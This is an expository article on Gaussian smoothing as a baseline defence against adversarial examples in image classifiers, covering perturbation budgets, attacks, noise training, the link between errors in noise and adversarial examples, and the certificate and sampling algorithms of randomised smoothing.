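# Gaussian smoothing as a baseline defence against adversarial examples

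## Adversarial examples and the kinds of Gaussian smoothing

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label. In a photograph, the change is often too small for a person to see. Researchers have studied the problem in neural networks since 2013 and proposed many defences, most of which stronger attacks soon broke. Gaussian smoothing is one of the simplest defences. The defender blurs the image, or adds random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, hoping to keep the attacker's change from affecting the label. The name covers four methods that behave differently under attack, and only one of them has a proof of robustness.

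### Perturbation budgets

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is a convenient running example. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of 3,072 numbers. If δ had no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck, and the label "truck" would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines an adversarial example as a changed input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε, called the perturbation budget, of the natural input x.

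Most work on images measures the distance with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|, or the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, and about 0.5 in ℓ2. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses this pair.

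These two budgets allow quite different attacks, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, or change every value equally by only about 2.3/255.

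Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to respect them. They argue for using them anyway because a model that fails within such a small, well-defined region will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Robustness within that region does not guarantee robustness against such an attacker.

### What attacks do, and what their failure shows

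Most attacks start from the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss changes when each of the input's 3,072 numbers changes slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the input. Its ℓ2 form minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ), where the penalty ℓ falls to zero once the wrong label has the highest score. The attack also searches over the constant c. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks and counts an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

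An attacker who computes gradients on the target needs white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker can at most query the target and read its outputs, or craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. They let the defender keep secret only the fresh randomness drawn for each prediction, as long as the attacker knows its distribution.

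A weak attack ignores the defence, or is too poorly optimised to test it. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence in order to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues give results against non-adaptive attacks very little weight, because existing attacks and their default settings were tuned on older defences and may malfunction on a new one. For example, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise added during both training and prediction. It kept 25.5% accuracy under a standard ℓ∞ attack of about 8/255, but 12.0% under an attack that averages its gradient over many draws of the noise. Such averaging is now routine for randomised models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a classifier with random internal starting states, averages over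 20 draws in its main AutoAttack test and also uses the gradient-free Square Attack and examples transferred from a separate network.

Such figures are robust accuracies. Each is an upper bound on true robustness, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget. If a classifier still labels 4,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly after an attack, its robust accuracy is 40%, but a better attack may find adversarial examples within the budget for some of those 4,000 images.

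Certified accuracy errs the other way. It counts the images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is also a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label. The methods that scale to large networks are conservative: as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain, they may decline to certify an image even when it has no adversarial example nearby. So certified accuracy is a lower bound. For one model, one norm and one ε, the order is

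certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy,

where clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images. (The last step holds because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's options.) One classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%. Sampling error aside, its true robustness at that radius must lie somewhere between the two, before anyone has run an attack at all.

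The ordering is no longer guaranteed if the norms differ. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is not a lower bound on robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255.

### Four methods with one name

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Random at prediction? | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | One image | A softer image, which the classifier then labels | No | No |
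| Noise training | Training images plus fresh noise | A classifier that predicts in the ordinary way | No | No |
| Single-draw noise | One image plus one noise sample | One label, which may change on a second try | Yes | Not for the label returned |
| Randomised smoothing | Many noisy copies of one image | The majority label and a certified radius | Yes, through sampling | Yes, in ℓ2 |

**Gaussian blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a Gaussian curve, and adds no randomness. It is used as a defence because adversarial perturbations tend to be fine-grained, and blurring removes fine detail. *BlurNet* (2019) measured this high-frequency noise in images of stop signs with adversarial stickers, and reported that blurring the output of the network's first layer helped more than blurring the image itself. An attacker can respond by making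 the perturbation larger or smoother. *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters* (2020) found blur useful against small perturbations but not larger ones. *LowKey* (2021), which describes a tool that alters people's photographs to defeat facial recognition, uses "Gaussian smoothing" to mean blur, but the meaning varies between papers, so readers have to check which operation was used. In *LowKey*, blurring the photographs just before recognition stopped perturbations computed without accounting for the blur, but not those computed with it included.

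**Noise training** adds a fresh Gaussian sample to each training image and keeps the label unchanged. It chooses parameters θ to minimise the average of J(θ, x + η, y), where η has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. No noise is added at prediction time, so the same image always gets the same label.

**Single-draw noise** adds one noise sample η to the input at prediction time and classifies the result once. Defenders usually combine it with noise training, because an ordinary network loses much of its accuracy on noisy images. Stalder and colleagues' network, described above, works this way.

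**Randomised smoothing** builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary model, the base classifier f. Cohen and colleagues define g(x) as the class that f is most likely to return for x + η, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that g returns the same class for every input within a certain ℓ2 distance of x, and that this distance grows with the margin between the most likely class and the runner-up. g is deterministic, but no one can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network, so in practice the defender runs f on many noisy copies of x, counts the labels and accepts a small chance of error. The noise is far larger than the perturbation it guards against. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise sample on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of about 14, while the attacker's perturbation is limited to 0.5.

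Single-draw noise and randomised smoothing are easy to confuse because both classify x + η. The robustness proof for randomised smoothing applies to the most probable label under noise, which a single draw does not always return. If the base classifier labels 60% of noisy copies "frog", a vote over many copies will almost certainly return "frog", but a single draw will return another label 40% of the time.

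### From heuristic to proof

Gaussian noise began as a heuristic defence. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) argued that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set, strengthens a model in only a few directions around each image. Gaussian noise covers many directions and takes almost no compute to generate. On CIFAR-10, they trained with ten noisy copies of every image at σ = 0.05, with and without an activation function that caps the size of signals inside the network. Noise training raised accuracy from 51.55% to 59.96% on FGSM examples crafted on a different network. Under three other transferred attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, the noise-trained network scored slightly below the undefended one.

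A white-box test followed within months. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their existing ℓ2 attack on it, which succeeded every time. The attack needed no modification because a noise-trained network is an ordinary deterministic network once training ends. On CIFAR-10, noise training increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find from 0.56 to 0.66, a bit under a fifth, and the capped activation brought it to 0.67.

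Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, moved the noise to prediction time and added a majority vote. They had sampled 10,000 random points around each of several adversarial versions of a handwritten zero. For most of these versions, the majority of the points were still labelled zero, which suggested that the adversarial examples lay just across the boundary between two classes. Their classifier takes the vote over 1,000 points sampled uniformly, rather than with Gaussian noise, from a small cube around the input. They chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 90.1%, and the success rate of the targeted Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack dropped from 100% to 2.6%.

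The drop to 2.6% comes from a weak attack, though. The vote has no usable gradient, so Cao and Gong computed the perturbations on the base classifier, where the attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. When they ran a version that continues well past the boundary, success returned to 100% at about twice the average perturbation. When they kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image across a range of such settings, the average was 0.26, against 0.18 for the undefended model. The defence helps, but much less than the 2.6% figure suggests.

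The first proof came from privacy research. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record only slightly changes the distribution of results. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise limits how far a small perturbation can shift the model's average score for each class, then a class with a large enough lead must stay in the lead. The paper's system, PixelDP, averages scores over repeated noisy runs and checks the size of that lead. It works with almost any architecture and certified a full-size ImageNet network, which earlier certified defences could not do.

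The guarantee was valid but pessimistic. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and obtained a larger radius from the same noise. They found that 100 noisy copies per image were enough in practice. They acknowledged that others had shown training with noise to be ineffective by itself, and attributed the difference to noise at prediction time and the theory behind it. Cohen and colleagues then derived the largest radius that can be proved from the class probabilities alone, and named the method "randomised smoothing".

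### Why use it as a baseline

A baseline is a well-understood method that needs little computation and that a new method should beat. Training with Gaussian noise adds little computation because it needs only one random draw per training image, whereas Stalder and colleagues put adversarial training at around nine times the arithmetic of ordinary training. Single-draw noise takes one extra line of code. Randomised smoothing needs a hundred or more runs of the network per prediction, but it gives a lower bound on robustness that no future attack can reduce.

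A baseline is needed because almost any disturbance of the input will defeat some weak attack. Suppose an elaborate preprocessing defence reaches 30% robust accuracy and single-draw noise reaches 28% at the same clean accuracy, both under well-made adaptive attacks with the same budget. The elaborate part then adds two percentage points, however large the reported improvement over an undefended model.

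Accuracy on noisy test images measures how well a classifier copes with random corruption. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* includes it as a secondary diagnostic. This measurement can be mistaken for a baseline comparison, which would use noise as a rival defence and run the same attacks against both defences.

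## Why errors in random noise predict adversarial examples

Accuracy on noisy images is closely related to adversarial robustness, though it is not a measure of it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier mislabels even a small share of the noisy copies of an image, there is probably an adversarial example close to the image itself. On this view, adversarial examples need no special explanation, such as strange pockets in the boundary between classes, and any method that reduces errors in noise should also push adversarial examples further away. The argument is exact for a flat boundary and roughly right for most of the networks they tested, but it fails for one well-known model.

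### The half-space model

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly, and suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance d from it, with every point beyond the boundary misclassified. The set of errors is then a half-space. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Movement parallel to the boundary brings the image no closer to it, so only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Gaussian noise of this kind has the same spread in every direction, so this component is a single Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy copy is an error when this number exceeds d, which happens with probability

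μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

(Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the distance is positive.) For a linear classifier, then, one can calculate the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example from the error rate in noise, without running an attack.

Ford and colleagues consider a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original image, well inside the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at a distance of about σ√n, where n is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, that is 5.54. So a classifier can correctly label 99 out of 100 images with random perturbations of about this length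 and still fail on a chosen perturbation 24 times shorter. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away at this noise level, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

### Why the gap grows with dimension

In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. Each extra coordinate makes the noise longer but leaves its component towards the boundary at about 0.1. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker can direct the whole perturbation towards it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025)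 gives a related result for linear regression on Gaussian data. As the dimension grows, the loss of accuracy needed to withstand all but a fixed share of random perturbations shrinks to zero, but the loss needed to withstand the worst perturbation does not.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same geometry and come to a much less encouraging conclusion about noise. They consider a flat boundary at distance ε from an image and draw random points uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the image. The probability that such a point falls on the wrong side is at most

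½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, the bound is about 1 in 10 million.

Their experiments broadly agree. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and in a typical pair a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the correctly classified test images. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. Perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack changed the label of only 2.6% of the images, and perturbations up to ten times as long changed the label of 41%. These rates are far higher than the bound allows for a flat boundary. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single gradient direction, so it may have overestimated the distance to the boundary.

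Sutton and colleagues conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples or defend against them. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues' results because the two papers scale the noise differently. The exponential bound applies when the length of the noise stays at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues fix the size of the noise per coordinate, so its length grows with √n and the error rate does not shrink. Sutton and colleagues warn that perturbations of this kind need separate treatment. Random noise therefore reveals nearby errors, provided that it is much longer than the attack.

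Their practical objection still applies to a fairly robust classifier. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million, a tester would need more than three million noisy copies of a single image to expect one error.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for sets of any shape, because real networks do not have flat boundaries. Let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of x lands in the error set. If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the error set is a half-space.

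This is the formula from the linear case, but here it is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. Among all error sets with the same probability under the noise, a half-space gives the largest median distance. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23, however the network was built or trained. At a given σ, the limit rises only if the network makes fewer errors in noise.

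The distance in the theorem starts from a noisy copy, however, and an attacker normally starts from the clean image. Imagine a classifier whose errors all lie outside a sphere of radius 5.71 around a clean CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land outside the sphere, and a typical noisy copy is 0.16 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23. Yet the clean image itself is 5.71 from the nearest error. No real classifier is likely to look like this, but the example satisfies the theorem, so the theorem alone cannot show that clean images have adversarial examples nearby. (The certificate for randomised smoothing uses the same formula, but for the majority vote.)

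### How closely real networks follow the prediction

For clean images, the evidence comes from measurements. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most of the results were close to this prediction.

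The fit is looser than the plots may suggest, because each plotted point is a median over 50 images and the search stopped at a distance of 1. PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper bounds. Even when the formula fits well for one class, it can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error, as it did for an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than the prediction.

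Noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerated noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the predicted relationship between the two, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest. It is therefore more robust to adversarial examples than its accuracy in noise indicates, unless PGD was worse at finding its errors.

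Ford and colleagues also measured distances from noisy copies, where the theorem does apply. All five networks were already close to the theoretical limit. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain from adversarial training in this test came from a lower error rate in noise.

### What noise training achieves without voting

Zantedeschi and colleagues hoped that Gaussian noise would make a network's confidence decrease gradually in all directions around each training image. Ford and colleagues found that training with this noise does improve robustness to small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, though less than adversarial training does. This fits the small gain Carlini and Wagner measured in their white-box test.

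Noise training does not even solve the problem it trains for. Ford and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network at several noise levels and tested each version in the same noise:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The network learned to handle noise on its training images, but much of that ability did not carry over to new ones. The failures were also spread across many images. For a model trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate in noise of at least 1 in 1,000. If the decision boundaries around those images are roughly flat, each image has an adversarial example within a distance of about 0.31.

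Sutton and colleagues, by contrast, found that noise training on CIFAR-10 did not significantly reduce susceptibility to attack and caused a large drop in accuracy. But their test was harsh. They used uniform rather than Gaussian noise, and the strongest noise could change a colour value by its entire range. They also counted an image as susceptible if any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 5 along the attack direction changed its label. That limit is ten times the usual 0.5, so they could easily have missed a modest gain at 0.5.

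The effect on other kinds of image damage is uneven. CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training (σ = 0.1) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 81.5% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
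| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |

Noise training raised overall accuracy by about five points, but on the most severe contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 19.4% with noise training. With more noise, at σ = 0.4, average accuracy over all corruptions was 74.7%, lower than the ordinary network's.

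*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail such as edges and grain, and low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark. Noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to rely less on fine detail. The network then resists noise, which disturbs fine detail, but becomes more sensitive to low-frequency changes, such as those caused by fog or altered contrast. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), adding random low-frequency perturbations to the training does not improve low-frequency robustness and even reduces accuracy on fog.

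Even the gains on noise can be fragile. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with noise, and it reached 57% accuracy on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly to the images. Its accuracy was 10% on the published version of the same noisy images, which had been JPEG-compressed, although people can barely see the difference between the two versions.

### The MNIST exception

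MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in which most pixels are nearly pure black or white. A widely studied network that Madry and colleagues adversarially trained on MNIST resists small ℓ∞ perturbations well. Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network, although the half-space model implies that it should be more accurate. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate and the ordinary one 96.9%. Under pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%.

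The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move a black pixel past it, so the attack has no effect on the background. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 has no such limit, and it pushes about 5% of the black pixels past 0.5, where the network treats them as white. The boundary between right and wrong answers is far from flat, so a high error rate in noise no longer implies an error close to the clean image.

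Ford and colleagues suggest accuracy in noise as a check on new defences, but a defence can fail that check and still resist small perturbations in one norm, as this model does. They think its robustness may be a case of overfitting to that norm. The model did better than the ordinary network under one of the four kinds of random disturbance they tried, a small warping of the digit's shape, and worse under the other three.

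A network can also make almost no errors in random noise and still have an adversarial example nearby. Stalder and colleagues analyse error regions of equal volume but different shape. If the errors near an image form a thin filament, random noise will almost never land in it, even when the filament passes very close to the image, but an attacker who follows the gradient may still find it.

### Later evidence on the link

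Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, tested adversarially trained networks in much stronger noise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, an ordinary network was 11.8% accurate and one adversarially trained in ℓ∞ was only 3.9% accurate, the reverse of what the link predicts. Much of the failure came from batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. Strong noise shifts the signals, so the recorded averages no longer fit. Re-estimating the averages on noisy images, without changing the rest of the network, raised accuracy to 53.4% for the adversarially trained network and 31.0% for the ordinary one.

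On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, the re-estimated figures were 74.2% for the adversarially trained network and 40.1% for the ordinary one. The first figure is well above the 62.2% that Ford and colleagues got by training directly on noise. The comparison is loose because the architectures differ, but higher figures than 62.2% are evidently possible. These results support the link between errors in noise and adversarial examples, and show that a badly calibrated layer can hide it.

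*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) provides weak evidence against the link Ford and colleagues draw between errors in noise and adversarial examples. The experiment varied the width of a bottleneck, an internal layer through which all of a network's information must pass. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with clean accuracy, while adversarial robustness stayed low throughout. So robustness to corruption can change a great deal with little change in adversarial robustness. The evidence is weak because adversarial robustness had little room to fall and the corruption score averages 15 types of damage, many of them quite unlike Gaussian noise.

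*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (June 2026) provides a more direct test. It describes a defence that adds random noise to a network's internal signals, matching how those signals vary together when the input is disturbed in a particular way. Noise modelled on the network's response to adversarial attacks made the network more robust. Noise modelled on its response to Gaussian-noised images worked about as well against white-box attacks, though slightly less well at small attack budgets. Noise modelled on its response to other natural image changes gave some protection, but less than these two. This suggests that Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations disturb a network's internal signals in similar ways, and that the link is much weaker for image corruptions in general.

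## How randomised smoothing works and what it proves

The half-space formula in the last section gives the exact distance to the nearest error when the boundary is flat, but a real network can have an error much closer than the formula predicts. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by using a new classifier, which returns the label the base classifier is most likely to give when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier's answer stays the same within the distance given by the same formula, whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary.

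### The certificate

As before, g(x) is the class that the base classifier f is most likely to return for x + η. Write pA for the probability of that class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with 1 − pA as the error rate in noise.

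Suppose σ = 0.5 and f assigns the label "frog" to at least 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius R is 0.64, and no perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 can change the smoothed label. If the second most common label gets only 5% of the copies and other classes share the rest, the radius rises to 0.73.

The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, even if the base classifier is random. It also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB, which matters because in practice both are estimates. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can also have a certificate.

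A larger σ can give a smaller radius, because f makes more mistakes in stronger noise. If raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered pA from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius would shrink from 0.64 to 0.52.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, frog and truck. The attacker moves the image from x to x + δ, which moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The smoothed label stays "frog" as long as f labels more than half of the shifted cloud "frog". The defender knows only that f labels 90% of the original cloud "frog", so the next step is to find, among all base classifiers that do this, the one that labels the least of the shifted cloud "frog".

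This classifier has to place its "frog" region so that it holds 90% of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one. At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original is exp(δᵀz/σ² + b), where b does not depend on z. The ratio therefore depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier fills its "frog" region with the points where the ratio is lowest, starting furthest from where the attacker is heading, until the region holds 90% of the original cloud. The region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

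That boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from x. When the attacker moves the image towards it, the share of noisy copies still labelled "frog" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, the share is 75% after a perturbation of length 0.3, 61% after 0.5 and exactly half at 0.64. Any other base classifier that starts with the same 90% keeps at least these shares. With more than two classes, the proof adds a second flat boundary for the runner-up, whose share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two worst-case shares are equal when the perturbation reaches length R.

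### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these probabilities, such as the flat-boundary classifier from the proof, whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation.

Earlier certificates proved smaller radii from the same probabilities. At σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the differential-privacy formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of 0.20 and the Rényi-divergence formula of Li and colleagues gives 0.52, compared with 0.64 here. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers interpret certificates, likewise calls the worst-case approach the best-performing of the three.

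A particular network may still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number and returns "truck" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "frog" everywhere else, with σ = 1. At x = 0, the noisy input lands in the truck interval 46% of the time, so the smoothed label is "frog", with a certified radius of only 0.1. Moving x in either direction makes "truck" less likely, so the smoothed label is "frog" everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The certified radius is small because it depends only on the two class probabilities at x = 0, and a classifier whose smoothed label changes just beyond 0.1 can have the same probabilities there.

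For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing changes no labels and the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary. For a neural network, the true distance can be larger than the certificate. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues ran a PGD attack on images with certified radius R, averaging each gradient over 1,000 noise samples. The attack changed the label of 17% of the images within 1.5R and 53% within 2R. So for about half of these images, the certificate is at least half of the true radius. The rest may be more robust, or the attack may have missed a perturbation within 2R that changes the label.

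### Predicting a label from samples

Since the defender has to estimate pA from noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues give one sampling algorithm for prediction and another for certification.

PREDICT returns only a label. It runs f on n noisy copies of x, counts the labels and takes the two most common. It then calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two classes were equally likely. If that probability is at most α, a failure probability chosen in advance, PREDICT returns the more common label. Otherwise it abstains. For example, with α = 0.001 and 100 copies, all labelled either "frog" or "truck", it returns a label if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. The probability that PREDICT returns a label different from g(x) is at most α.

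On ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the results were:

| Noisy copies per image | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most of the abstentions at 100 copies fell on images that g mislabels anyway, so the extra copies add little accuracy.

However, an attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. The certificate guarantees only that the right label stays ahead, possibly by very little. In the frog example, a perturbation of 0.6 is inside the certified radius but can reduce the frog share to 53%. With 100 copies, PREDICT would then abstain almost every time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a set margin. The ordinary certificate may be weaker than it appears for a system that must always answer, such as one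 in a moving vehicle.

### Certifying a radius from samples

CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, or abstains. It has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Calculate from this count a lower confidence bound L on pA, a number that is no higher than the true pA with probability at least 1 − α.
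4. If L is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

CERTIFY uses fresh copies for the estimate because the label that wins the first count may have won partly by luck, so reusing that count would inflate the estimate. A wrong candidate is fairly harmless because its true probability is usually below one half. In that case, L exceeds one half with probability at most α, so CERTIFY nearly always abstains.

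Cohen and colleagues calculate L with the Clopper–Pearson method, which sets L to the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with frequency α. More copies bring L closer to the observed share. Suppose 90% of the copies get the candidate label, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. With 100 copies, L is 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. With 1,000 copies the radius is 0.56, and with 100,000 it is 0.63, just below the 0.64 we would get if we knew the true probability was 90%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that Clopper–Pearson bounds are somewhat conservative, and gives a tighter randomised interval and a way to sample without fixing n in advance.

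CERTIFY sets the runner-up's probability to pB = 1 − L instead of estimating it. This is the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining probability usually goes to one class, so the loss in certified radius tends to be small. The loss can be larger under strong noise, which spreads the labels across more classes. For example, at σ = 1, a top class with probability 0.45 and a runner-up with 0.20 would have a true certified radius of 0.36, but CERTIFY abstains because 0.45 is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses the radius based on both probabilities for such cases and cautions that its confidence intervals need extra care because the estimates depend on one another.

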